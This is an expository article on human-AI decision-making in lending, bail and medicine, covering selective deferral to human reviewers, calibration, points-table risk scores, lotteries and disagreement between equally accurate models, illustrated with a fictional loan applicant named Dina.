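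The method worked best on the tumour task, where two models, trained on data from different hospitals, were each wrong 31% of the time but tended to fail on different images. When the method gave each model half the images, the error rate fell to about 23%. In further tests on the savings data, the gains were larger when each decision-maker had the advantage on more of the cases. If officers and models succeed and fail on the same applications, careful assignment helps very little.

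These results provide little evidence about how well the method would work with loan officers. Only the photograph task involved a person, a single volunteer who gave answers for 200 images. In the other tasks, both decision-makers were models. Random assignment is also easy to beat, and Wu and colleagues did not compare their method with simply deferring the least certain cases. The system received immediate feedback on whether each answer was right, whereas a bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

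### What happened when people checked facts

Economists have tested selective deferral with many more people. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people in the United States to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20. GPT-4o, an AI model from 2024, had estimated the probability that each statement was true, without access to the internet.

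In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability estimate. They were right more often than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%. At 50%, where the AI's estimate was no better than a guess, people were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, where the AI was more confident, people would have done better to follow it, but they often trusted their own judgement.

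This suggested letting the AI decide when it is confident and leaving the rest to people. A second group of participants tested this policy against the alternatives.

| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases and people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
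| The AI decides confident cases and people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Sending only the unclear cases to people worked best, but it beat full automation by only 1.6 percentage points. Showing people the AI's estimate for those cases made no significant difference, probably because an estimate near 50% carries very little information. A bank could therefore hide the estimate from its officers with little effect on the results, and doing so would help them form an independent view.

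Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) reports a similar conclusion from a study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz. The radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's predictions and overlooked how much those predictions overlapped with what they already knew. Unless training could correct these mistakes, it was usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to a radiologist with AI help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses the second mistake, which it calls correlation neglect. A loan officer who reads Dina's thin credit file and agrees with the model may feel that two sources support refusing her, although both opinions come from the same file.

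The fact-checking study also shows how the case for deferral changes as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues used their measurements of human accuracy to calculate what would happen with a web-connected GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% correct | 86.4% correct |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 74.1% correct | 83.0% correct |
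| Share of cases deferred under the best policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain from deferral over full automation | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

Each extra correct answer takes about 20 human reviews with the older model and about 35 with the newer one. Reviewing the deferred cases is less worthwhile with the newer model because most of its estimates for them lie near 33% or 69%, where people are barely more accurate than the AI. Agarwal and colleagues did not subtract the cost of a review. If each review costs the bank as much as 0.05 of an error, the 13.9 reviews for every 100 statements would cost as much as 0.7 of an error and prevent only 0.4, so the bank would have to defer fewer cases or none. If people decided everything with the newer model's help, accuracy would fall by more than three points.

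These calculations assume that people would respond to the newer model's estimates just as they did to the older one's. They also concern amateurs who judged statements using the same web that the AI could search. A loan officer who can call Dina's employer has information that even a better model would lack, unless the bank gave the model the same access.

### Scores that cannot be trusted

Chow's rule works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the model assigns a 10% chance of error to each of 1,000 applications but is wrong about 30% of them. The bank defers none of these and makes 300 mistakes. If officers had decided them with a 15% error rate, they would have made 150 mistakes, and the reviews would have cost as much as another 50 mistakes. When the model is overconfident, then, the cases that most need review don't reach officers. Officers also waste time on easy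 cases if the model is underconfident.

If a bank has enough past cases with known outcomes, it can correct the scores. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the AI's raw scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. They had the correct answer for every statement, but Dina's bank knows the outcome only for people who got a loan, so it can check a score of 80% much more easily than her 38%. It would also have to repeat the correction as the economy and its customers change.

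A model can be calibrated on average and still be unsuitable for choosing which cases people should review. If its 38% estimates are too low for recent immigrants and too high for everyone else, the errors can cancel out and the model will look perfectly calibrated overall. A model that gave every applicant the average repayment rate would also be calibrated, but the bank could not use its identical scores to pick out the unclear cases.

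Learning to defer has its own calibration problem, because the system must also estimate how likely the reviewer is to be right. Mou and colleagues list two papers, from 2022 and 2023, that modify Mozannar and Sontag's method to address this. Asking reviewers how sure they are cannot replace that estimate, because people can be confident and wrong. In the fact-checking experiment, 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true.

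### Reviewers who change

A reviewer's error rate can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If the loan officer's error rate similarly rose from 15% to 28%, the threshold for deferral would rise from 0.20 to 0.33. Case C, where the model's chance of error is 0.22, should then go to the model. Case D would still go to the officer, but the review would save only 0.02 of an error instead of 0.15.

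To deal with this, Mou and colleagues built a system that learns how a reviewer's accuracy usually changes over a session and tracks the reviewer's recent right and wrong answers. They compared it with ordinary learning to defer, which ignores time. In an image-labelling task with three simulated reviewers, based on real people's accuracy over time, the new system raised the share of correct decisions by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. The gains were similar when they replayed the real people's answers, but the smallest was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

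Mou and colleagues also tested the system on chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week. They measured how often the system rated a patient with a given condition as more likely to have it than a patient without it. This rose from 79.2% to 83.6%. They had exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain in a real hospital could be smaller.

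Most of the improvement in the image task came from knowing the usual pattern, and removing all feedback on recent answers lowered the score by at most 0.36 points. A bank could therefore send officers fewer cases late in the morning without waiting years for loan outcomes. Feedback helped more when a reviewer departed from the usual pattern. But the system learns about reviewers only from the cases it defers to them, so if it stops deferring to a tired officer, it may not detect that the officer has recovered. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use these records to monitor individual workers.

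### Who gets a person

Selective deferral can treat groups differently even if the bank applies the same threshold to everyone. Credit scores are less accurate for minority and low-income applicants, so the model will probably defer more of them. Suppose it defers 40% of applicants with thin files (little credit history) and 10% of the rest, and each review takes 30 days. Applicants with thin files then wait 12 days on average, compared with three for the others. Those with thin files may get better decisions, but only if the loan officers are good at judging such files.

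Madras and colleagues point out that if a reviewer is biased against a group, a less biased model should defer that group's cases less often. For instance, if officers are wrong about 15% of applicants in one group and 30% in another, the thresholds for human review become 20% and 35%. If the model has a 25% chance of being wrong about an applicant, that applicant would get a human review in the first group but not in the second. This reduces mistakes, but it denies some people a human hearing because the bank's officers make more mistakes about their group. Those applicants could reasonably reply that the bank should train or replace the officers.

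Madras and colleagues recommend measuring fairness in the final decisions, whether the model or a person made them. Their training method can add a penalty when the combined system wrongly approves or refuses one group more often than another. In simulations with biased and inconsistent reviewers, training the model to pass some cases to people made the whole system fairer, more accurate or both. The penalty does not equalise waiting times or access to a reviewer, so a bank would have to track those separately.

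Selective deferral helps least the people about whom the model is confident but wrong. If the bank treats 8,000 applications as clear and the model is wrong about 2% of them, 160 people get the wrong decision and no officer sees their files. If the model confidently underrates a whole group, many of the 160 may belong to that group. Sending officers a random sample of the clear cases would help the bank discover such a pattern, but most of the 160 would still have to appeal before a person looked at their case.

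## The case for published rules, fixed defaults or lotteries

Selective deferral still relies on a model to pick out the unclear cases and on officers to decide them well. Some critics would give both less discretion and instead settle cases by a short rule that anyone can check, a fixed default in favour of the person affected, or a lottery when there are too few places for everyone who deserves one.

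### Whether to predict at all

If good models often disagree about individuals, perhaps nobody can predict the outcome well enough to base decisions on the prediction. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a broader case against any system that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and then decides about the person on that basis. This includes the lending model at Dina's bank but not Norway's sickness benefit software, which applies rules that officials wrote and predicts nothing.

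Developers usually promise that predictive systems are accurate, fair and cheap to run. The researchers argue that an organisation has no good reason to use such a system if these promises fail, and they describe seven problems that tend to make them fail.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A model can predict who will miss court, but a simple reminder might get them there |
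| The model predicts a stand-in for what matters | Police records show arrests, not crimes |
| The people in the data differ from those the model assesses | A lender sees repayment only from people who got loans |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two features nearly matched COMPAS, an American reoffending tool with access to 137 |
| Error rates differ between groups | COMPAS wrongly flags Black defendants more often than White ones |
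| A proper appeal is expensive | Explaining decisions and reviewing complaints uses up the savings |
| People adapt to the model | Borrowers take out store cards to raise their credit scores |

"Against Predictive Optimization" examined eight systems, including tools for credit, hiring and child protection, and found at least partial evidence of each of seven problems in every system. Because the problems come from the method itself, new systems are expected to share them. The paper argues that developers should have to justify a system before anyone uses it, whereas at present critics have to show that it did harm. The evidence is uneven, however, and for one life insurance tool it is only partial for all seven problems.

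Disagreement between models is mainly evidence that an outcome is hard to predict, though good models can also agree and be wrong. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues cite a study by Lum and colleagues in which models that predict missed court dates could put defendants with the same true risk into very different risk groups.

Defenders of prediction reply that some decisions need only a forecast. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compare them to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, since carrying one doesn't affect the rain. Their main example is hip and knee replacement, which does little good for a patient who dies within a year. They calculate that moving operations from the riskiest 10% of patients to others would avoid 10,512 futile operations. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues point out that the same policy would postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, nearly four for every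 futile operation avoided.

Defenders can also reply that the alternatives have many of the same problems. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang argue that hand-written rules are crude, rarely tested and open to lobbying by groups that want priority. Judges are inconsistent, and the New York bail study suggests that a model would outperform them. Showing that predictions are poor therefore does not show that a rule or an official would do better. The argument against prediction is a stronger case for demanding evidence from developers than for giving up prediction. The critics who make it also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause serious harm.

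One of their examples of a good alternative is the early distribution of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States, which prioritized people by broad categories such as age and occupation. People could work out when their turn would come, and the public could argue about whether nurses should go first. But Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, cites a study arguing that vaccinating the most socially active people first would have saved vastly more lives. He adds that this policy would have rewarded people for taking risks and neglected a duty to protect the frail.

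### How to build a points table

Many published rules take the form of a points table. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) gives the example of CHADS₂, a stroke-risk score with points chosen by a panel of experts. A patient gets two points for an earlier stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older. The risk of stroke is 1.9% for a patient with no points and 18.2% for a patient with all six points.

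A computer can also choose the points from past cases. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, do this with a method they call select-regress-and-round. If Dina's bank wanted a rule with three questions, it would work like this, with invented weights:

1. **Select.** The bank adds one feature at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the predictions, and stops at three.
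2. **Regress.** It fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that gives each feature a weight. A steady job gets 1.1, a long credit history 0.6 and a recent missed payment −1.7.
3. **Round.** It rescales the weights so that the largest, ignoring signs, becomes 3, and rounds them all to whole numbers. The steady job gets 1.1 × 3 ÷ 1.7 = 1.94, which rounds to 2 points. The long credit history gets 1 point and the missed payment −3.

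Dina gets two points for her job and none for her short credit history, and she has never missed a payment. She gets the loan if the bank lends at two points or more. If it requires three, it refuses her, but she can see which point she lacks.

Jung and colleagues built a table of this kind to estimate whether a defendant would miss court. They used the records of 165,000 people whom a large city prosecutor's office in the United States had charged with nonviolent offences. Anyone can work out their own score by adding the points for their age to the points for their record.

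| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

With a cut-off of 10.5, the court releases anyone who scores 10 or less and sets bail for everyone else. A 24-year-old who has missed one court date scores 12 and faces bail, while a 28-year-old with the same record scores 10 and goes free. The table also makes it easy to see that nobody with a clean record and nobody over 50 faces bail.

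Rounding the weights at the end can distort the estimated risks. Ustun and Rudin avoid this with a method called RiskSLIM, which searches directly among tables with small whole-number points. It looks for the table with the lowest total penalty, counting one penalty for giving low probabilities to what actually happened and another for each question the table uses. The score *s*, which includes a fixed starting value, then gives the risk:

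risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the search runs to completion, it also proves that no other table within the same limits scores better on the training data. If even the best table performs badly, the designers know their limits are too strict. A related method, SLIM, minimises wrong yes-or-no decisions at one cut-off and does not estimate risks.

### How much accuracy simple rules lose

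In the bail example, judges had released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants missed court. Jung and colleagues estimate that their two-question table would release 84% without bail, so about half as many people would face bail, and that the share of all defendants who missed court would rise only to 13.6%. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, performed almost identically with 64 features.

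Like the New York figures, these estimates are subject to the selective labels problem. The researchers tested how much this could matter by supposing that an unrecorded trait doubled a defendant's odds of release and also doubled or halved the odds of missing court. Their estimate typically changed by only about half a percentage point.

Simple rules lost more accuracy in a test on 22 public datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and heart disease. The researchers measured how often a method ranked someone with the outcome above someone without it. Tables with at most five questions did so 87% of the time on average, about as often as logistic regression using every available feature. Random forests did so 92% of the time. A lender with thousands of applicants might reasonably consider that gap too large.

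Jung and colleagues also explain why the losses are not larger. A yes-or-no decision depends only on which side of the cut-off a score falls, so small changes in scores reverse few decisions. They treat simplification as adding random noise to the scores of a full model, and assume that both the scores and the noise follow bell curves. If the full model ranks a proportion *A* of pairs correctly, the simple rule ranks this proportion correctly:

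Φ(Φ⁻¹(*A*) ÷ √(1 + γ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores among people with the same outcome. If *A* is 92% and γ is 0.25, the simple rule ranks about 90% of pairs correctly. If γ is 1, the figure falls to 84%.

In a 2026 test in Catalonia, Singh and Castillo found that points tables predicted reoffending almost as well as CatBoost, a complex model that outside auditors had recommended to replace the prisons' RisCanvi tool. For 1,881 people released in 2019, balanced accuracy (the average of the percentages of reoffenders and non-reoffenders classified correctly) was 70.0% for the points tables and 70.7% for CatBoost. However, the tables could draw on 43 features, so they would be harder to apply by hand than the bail table.

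### Objections to simple rules

A points table is itself one of many equally good rules. The 78 alternative models for RisCanvi were all points tables, and they gave conflicting answers for about 30% of people. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) reports that RiskSLIM produced the same table in all five training runs when predicting violent reoffending within two years in Kentucky, but other tables could still be about as accurate.

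Supporters can reply that publishing the table lets people argue about it before they know whom it will favour, and that the bank then has to apply it to everyone. Dina could still argue for a different table, but nobody could quietly replace it, and she could check the sum herself.

Another objection is that a tiny difference can have serious consequences. Under the bail table, a 25-year-old with one missed court date faces bail, but would go free if the hearing were after his next birthday. A table has few possible scores, so a single point can represent a large difference in risk. In one reoffending table in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), an extra point raises the predicted risk from 26.9% to 50.0%.

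Every cut-off creates this problem, including the one that turns Gita away at 49%. A published table only makes it easier to see. The court could make the consequences more gradual, for instance by sending reminders to people just above the cut-off and setting bail only for those well above it.

Publishing a rule also shows people how to manipulate it. This matters little when a rule adds points for missed court dates, because defendants avoid the points by turning up. It matters more if a bank rewards people for holding several credit cards, since applicants may open accounts they do not need.

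Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan raised a deeper objection to simple rules in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019). They proved that, under certain assumptions, every simple rule has a more complex alternative that is both more efficient and better for a disadvantaged group. Simple rules put different people in the same category, so members of the disadvantaged group who would do well if assessed separately can receive a low score.

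Suppose a bank's rule uses only credit history. Among people with short histories, 90% of those with steady jobs repay, compared with 40% of the rest. These rates are the same for immigrants and people born in the country. But only 30% of the immigrants with short histories have steady jobs, compared with 60% of the others. So 55% of these immigrants repay, compared with 70% of the others. A bank that ignores jobs therefore has a financial reason to treat immigrants worse. If it asked about jobs, it would learn nothing more about applicants' chances of repaying from knowing who was an immigrant. Dina, an immigrant with a steady job, loses out because the rule is too simple to take her job into account.

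The theorem shows that a better complex rule exists, but not that a bank will find it or that the complex model it buys will be fairer. In the Catalan test, the share of people wrongly flagged as likely reoffenders differed between groups by up to 2.5 percentage points under the points tables and 11.4 percentage points under CatBoost. In the training data, however, the gap was larger under the points tables, at 30.1 percentage points against 17.8 under CatBoost. Singh and Castillo then searched for tables with similar error rates across groups, and found some that were nearly as accurate. A simple rule is not necessarily fair, but designers can still test it for unfairness and reduce it.

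### Giving people the benefit of the doubt

A rule can also settle doubtful cases with a fixed default. For pretrial detention, some researchers would make release the default for nearly everyone. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short jail stay is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk.

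Singh and Castillo tested a narrower default, for prisoners about whom good models disagree. Under their lowest-risk policy, each prisoner receives the lowest score that any of the 78 tables gives, so the system flags someone as a likely reoffender only if all 78 tables do.

Such a policy would change a great many decisions if the tables often disagreed, but any two of them agreed about 91% of people on average. To see how low this figure could have been, suppose that *r* out of *K* models are wrong about someone. Then *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs of models disagree about that person. Total disagreement is highest when the models spread their errors evenly across people, and lowest when they all make the same mistakes. If the average number of models that are wrong about a person, μ, is a whole number, the worst case is:

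lowest average agreement = 1 − μ(*K* − μ) ÷ [*K*(*K* − 1) ÷ 2]

The four linear models in the earlier toy example reach this limit. Each is wrong about a different 25 of the 100 people, so exactly one model is wrong about each person. That model disagrees with the other three, so 3 of the 6 pairs of models disagree and agreement is 50%. For 78 models with an average error rate of 35%, which is roughly the rate for a single points table in the Catalan test, the limit is about 54%. The real tables agreed much more often because they mostly made the same mistakes.

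The lowest-risk policy missed 31.1% of reoffenders, compared with 17.0% for a single points table and 84.3% for the model now in use. The table below applies the error rates from the test to 1,000 released prisoners, of whom 290 reoffend and return to prison.

| Method | Reoffenders missed | Others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Current RisCanvi model | 244 | 37 |
| CatBoost | 35 | 331 |
| A single points table | 49 | 305 |
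| Lowest risk from 78 tables | 90 | 197 |

Compared with a single table, the policy misses 41 more reoffenders but wrongly flags 108 fewer people. Anyone who considers a missed reoffender more than about 2.6 times as bad as a wrong flag should prefer the single table. The comparison with the current model is less informative, because that model flags hardly anyone.

The policy may not account for the whole difference. The 78 tables also had to have similar error rates across groups, a requirement that did not apply to the single table. The tables probably overestimated risk, too. Their training data left out people released between 2015 and 2018 who had not reoffended, because five years had not yet passed, so about 55% of the people in the training data were reoffenders, compared with 29% in the test. Almost any change that lowered the scores might therefore have improved accuracy. Singh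 and Castillo found that their policy had higher balanced accuracy than combining the tables or choosing one at random, but these comparisons do not show whether raising the cut-off on a single table would have worked as well.

They also defend the policy on legal grounds. Criminal law traditionally resolves doubt in favour of the accused, and Spanish prison law already describes the final assessment of an inmate as a judgement of probability. An inmate usually cannot see how the model works, let alone find an equally good one that would give a lower score. The policy automatically gives inmates what they could otherwise get only by winning an appeal. It may also be harder to bypass than a correction by staff. According to Singh and Castillo, prosecutors have opposed parole by citing a high RisCanvi score that staff had already lowered.

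The result depends on how many models are used, because each added model can only lower an inmate's score. With enough models, the system might flag almost nobody. A prison service would therefore have to decide in advance which models qualify and publish that decision. Otherwise, officials could change release rates by adding or removing models.

### When there are too few places

A favourable default works best when helping one person takes nothing from another. But if a training course has 100 places and 250 applicants rank in the top 100 under at least one good model, the organiser cannot accept them all. Loans fall in between, because a bank could approve every doubtful applicant, but more loans would go unpaid.

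In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue for lotteries in such cases. They build on the philosopher John Broome, who held that people can have a claim to something because they need or deserve it, and that a slightly stronger claim does not cancel a weaker one. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 51% chance of survival and the other 49%. A hospital that always picks the patient with the higher number gives the other no chance. Broome proposed a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim, which here would give the first patient a 51% chance of getting the kidney and the second a 49% chance.

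Lotteries can also prevent the same people from being rejected everywhere. An arbitrary refusal by one employer may do an applicant little harm, because other employers will judge differently. This protection disappears if they all use the same model. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring software vendor. Suppose five employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If they all follow one ranking, 75% of the applicants get no interview, compared with 24% if each employer draws lots separately.

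A lender could use chance in a similar way by picking one of its good models at random for each application. Dina's bank would lose no accuracy on average, since its two models are equally accurate, and Dina would have an even chance of a loan. If three banks did this independently, her chance of at least one approval would be 87.5%. But the two models also disagree about Finn, who would not repay, so he would have the same chance. Repeated draws help everyone the models disagree about, including people every bank should refuse.

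The most serious objection to a lottery is that the wrong person may win. The philosopher Brad Hooker argued against Broome that it would be very unfair for someone with a trivial claim to beat someone whose life was at stake. Even a weighted draw allows this. Lotteries can also waste useful information. Jain and colleagues analysed Swiss records from 2003 and found that 44% of job seekers who got no special help were still out of work after a year. Among the quarter whom prediction models ranked as most at risk, the figure was 63%. If an employment office chose people for extra help by lot instead of by predicted risk, more places would go to people who would soon have found work anyway.

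Jain and colleagues therefore recommend a partial lottery that uses the ranking for the clearest cases. In one version, the top-ranked people receive half the places, and the rest go to people near the cut-off by weighted draw. The share of places going to people who would have stayed unemployed fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

Another version uses disagreement between models. The researchers trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data. Anyone all 11 versions placed in the top quarter got help. Anyone else placed there by at least one version entered a lottery for the remaining places, and their chance depended on how many versions had placed them there. With random forests, the lottery filled about a third of the places and the loss was 0.2 points. With single decision trees, which disagreed much more, it filled nearly three-quarters of the places and the loss was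 1.4 points.

Jain and colleagues suggest that such losses may be illusory, because the predictions and the claims behind them are so uncertain. This is hard to accept for the larger loss, because they measured it using people's actual outcomes. A loss of 1.4 points means that about 14 more places in every 1,000 go to someone who did not need one. A partial lottery is easier to defend when the models agree about most people, because it then leaves less to chance. It may still be unpopular, because survey participants strongly disliked random choice.

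The researchers do not want lotteries in criminal justice, because a court must judge each defendant separately and one person's release does not depend on another's detention. They also reject the idea that inconsistent officials already provide enough randomness. Officials' errors often fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, whereas a proper lottery follows known odds.

A lottery also leaves the number of places fixed, although an organisation could sometimes add places with the money it would spend on a model. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that under certain conditions, wider access does more good than better targeting. On the Swiss figures, an employment office that chose people entirely by lot would need about 144 places to reach as many of the long-term unemployed as a model reaches with 100. On that measure, the model is worth buying only if it costs less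 than about 44 extra places.

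## How many predictions are ambiguous, and how far combining models helps

Deferral, favourable defaults and partial lotteries all apply to people about whom good models disagree, so an organisation needs to know how many such people there are. Published estimates range from about 1% to more than half. The studies differ in both their data and their counting methods, and one method can give a figure nearly five times as high as another for the same cases.

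### Three ways to count

Suppose Dina's bank has 100 applicants and 50 rival models, all nearly as accurate as the one it installed. Each rival would reverse the decision for one applicant, and no two would reverse the same one. Ambiguity is the share of applicants whose decision at least one rival would reverse, so here it is 50%. Yet switching to any one rival would change only 1% of decisions, and any two rivals would disagree about only two applicants.

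Ambiguity is so high because a single model with a different prediction is enough to count a person as affected, even if thousands of others agree. It can also rise but never fall as the bank adds models, while the typical disagreement between two randomly chosen models doesn't tend to rise. Ambiguity is the right figure for a lawyer who wants to know how many applicants could point to a rival model that would have approved them, but typical disagreement is more useful to a manager planning human review.

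*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* describes 1,500 neural networks trained on medical images in batches of 50. The networks in each batch differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. In one batch for breast ultrasounds, the 50 networks were not unanimous on 50% of the images, but two networks picked at random disagreed on only about 11%. In one batch for blood cells, the figures were 1.2% and 0.4%.

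Neither figure describes how uncertain a particular person's result is. For that, Cooper, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Variance, Self-Consistency, and Arbitrariness in Fair Classification*, proposed self-consistency, the probability that two models trained by the same method on different samples of the data agree about that person. If *n* models vote, with *a* votes one way and *b* the other, it is:

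self-consistency = 1 − 2*ab* ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1))

There are *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs of models, and *ab* of those pairs disagree. With 100 models, the formula gives these results:

| Votes | Self-consistency |
|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 1.00 |
| 97 to 3 | 0.94 |
| 86 to 14 | 0.76 |
| 75 to 25 | 0.62 |
| 55 to 45 | 0.50 |

The scale effectively runs from 0.5 to 1, because two models whose predictions are coin tosses would still agree half the time. Even when 75% of models agree on a prediction for someone, two models drawn at random from the whole group would disagree about that person 38% of the time.

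Cooper and colleagues trained about 100 random forests on data about COMPAS, the American reoffending tool, and found an average self-consistency of 0.73, so two forests would disagree on 27% of defendants on average. About half of the defendants scored below 0.7. Nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5, so their predictions depended almost entirely on which past cases happened to be in the training sample.

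### Which models count as equally good

The count also depends on how thoroughly researchers search for rival models. Marx and colleagues ran a very thorough search. For each person in the COMPAS data, they looked for the most accurate linear model that would reverse that person's prediction, and counted the person as affected if its error rate was within one percentage point of the best model's. By this measure, 44% of predictions were ambiguous. The largest share of predictions that any single rival would change was 17%, far below the theoretical limit of about 66% for a model that is wrong about a third of the time. Singh and Castillo likewise found that models predicting reoffending with similar accuracy agreed much more often than in the theoretical worst case.

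They then fitted 1,100 versions of a standard logistic regression with different settings, as an ordinary analyst might. This method found ambiguity of only 10%, and the largest change from a single switch was 7%. A bank that tries a few variants of its model and finds little disagreement could therefore have missed much more.

Both figures rise as the permitted gap in accuracy grows, because more models qualify as rivals. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) confirmed this on the COMPAS data for rule lists, which are chains of if-then rules. With a gap of one percentage point, 29% of people received conflicting predictions, and switching to a single rival could change the predictions for 11%. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* found that the results also varied considerably with the performance measure on which rivals had to match the best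 model.

The one-percentage-point gap is a convention. A better-founded approach is to treat models as equally accurate when the available test cases can't distinguish them. In the medical study, the breast ultrasound test set had only 156 images, so by one statistical method a network with an error rate of 9.6% was indistinguishable from others with error rates as high as about 21%. For abdominal scans, with 8,825 test images, the corresponding range for one type of network was only 4.0% to 4.9%. A lender with many thousands of completed loans could therefore justify a narrower gap than a small hospital could.

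The choice of statistical test also affects how much ambiguity is reported. For those abdominal scans, the researchers' main method, which compares overall error rates, ruled out only two of the 50 networks. McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where one model is right and the other wrong, left just 12% of the other networks indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. An organisation that wants to report little ambiguity could choose the stricter test.

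Adding a second criterion, such as fairness, may still leave more than one model to choose from. Marx and colleagues found 102 linear models that were within one percentage point of the best on accuracy and also nearly the best at treating racial groups alike.

### Measured shares

The 44% figure for COMPAS is widely quoted, often with another early figure, 69.4% for decision trees. Meyer and colleagues give both and credit the second to Cooper and colleagues. The two figures are not comparable, because Marx and colleagues searched for any linear model that could reverse a prediction, while Cooper and colleagues retrained models on random samples of the data. In Cooper and colleagues' own results for decision trees, 62% to 64% of defendants had a self-consistency below 0.75.

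Both figures are now mainly of historical interest. They come from one American dataset on a subject where even the best models are wrong about a third of the time. Later work also covers medical images.

| Data | Models compared | Who counts as affected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (Marx and colleagues, 2020) | All linear models within one point | Anyone a rival would reverse | 44% |
| COMPAS (the same study) | 1,100 logistic regressions | Anyone a rival would reverse | 10% |
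| COMPAS (*Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, 2022) | All rule lists within one point | Anyone a rival would reverse | 29% |
| COMPAS (Cooper and colleagues, 2023) | 101 random forests | Self-consistency below 0.75 | 54% |
| Medical images (*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, 2025) | 50 neural networks | Any disagreement | 1.2% to 50% |

Predictions are more ambiguous for some groups than for others, but the studies disagree on which. For predictions of violent reoffending, Marx and colleagues found that a rival model could reverse the result for 72.9% of African American defendants and 37.2% of white ones. For the risk of any rearrest, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* put the figure at 39% for African Americans, 49% for white defendants and 98% for Hispanic ones. Cooper and colleagues measured self-consistency and found almost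 the same average for white defendants as for all others. A worst-case search may find differences that retraining the same kind of model does not.

Language models add another source of ambiguity, because the same model may respond differently if someone rewords an application or changes the order of the possible answers. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) studies this kind of arbitrariness in a single fixed model, along with random variation between runs. A bank that uses a language model to assess applications could measure this arbitrariness with the formula above by running Dina's application through the model 100 times, in different wordings that mean the same thing, and counting the approvals and refusals. If 55 came out one way and 45 the other, her result would be as arbitrary as if the bank had picked one of 100 models that split the same way.

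### Training many models and deferring the close votes

If the trouble comes from relying on one model, an obvious remedy is to use many. A set of models whose answers are combined, usually by a vote or an average, is called an ensemble. Cooper and colleagues added a way for the ensemble to decline to answer:

1. Draw a random sample of past cases, as large as the original set, in which the same case may appear more than once. Statisticians call this a bootstrap sample.
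2. Train a model on that sample, and repeat both steps until there are 101 models.
3. Let all 101 models vote on a new case, and calculate its self-consistency.
4. If self-consistency is at least 0.75, follow the majority. Otherwise, defer the case.

The threshold of 0.75 is stricter than it looks, because with 101 models, at least 87 have to agree before the system makes a decision. The organisation can choose a different threshold, but unlike Chow's rule, the procedure doesn't include a way to work out where to set it, since it doesn't account for the cost of a review or the reviewer's mistakes.

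Because this can defer a great many cases, Cooper and colleagues also tested a two-stage version. Each of the 101 voters is itself an ensemble of up to 51 models, and its answer is the simple majority vote of those models. Much of the random variation cancels out inside each ensemble, so the 101 voters agree more often. On the usual research datasets, the whole procedure took less than an hour of computing time.

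The next table gives results for COMPAS and for a Taiwanese dataset on credit card customers who may default. Ranges cover two groups, white and non-white defendants for COMPAS and women and men for the Taiwanese dataset. Error rates for ensembles cover only the cases the ensembles decided.

| Data and type of model | Error of a single model | One-stage error | One-stage deferral rate | Two-stage error | Two-stage deferral rate |
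|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 33% | 28–29% | 22–23% | 31–32% | 4% |
| COMPAS, decision trees | 38–39% | 22–24% | 62–64% | 32–33% | 12–15% |
| COMPAS, random forests | 36–37% | 23–24% | 54% | 30–32% | 11% |
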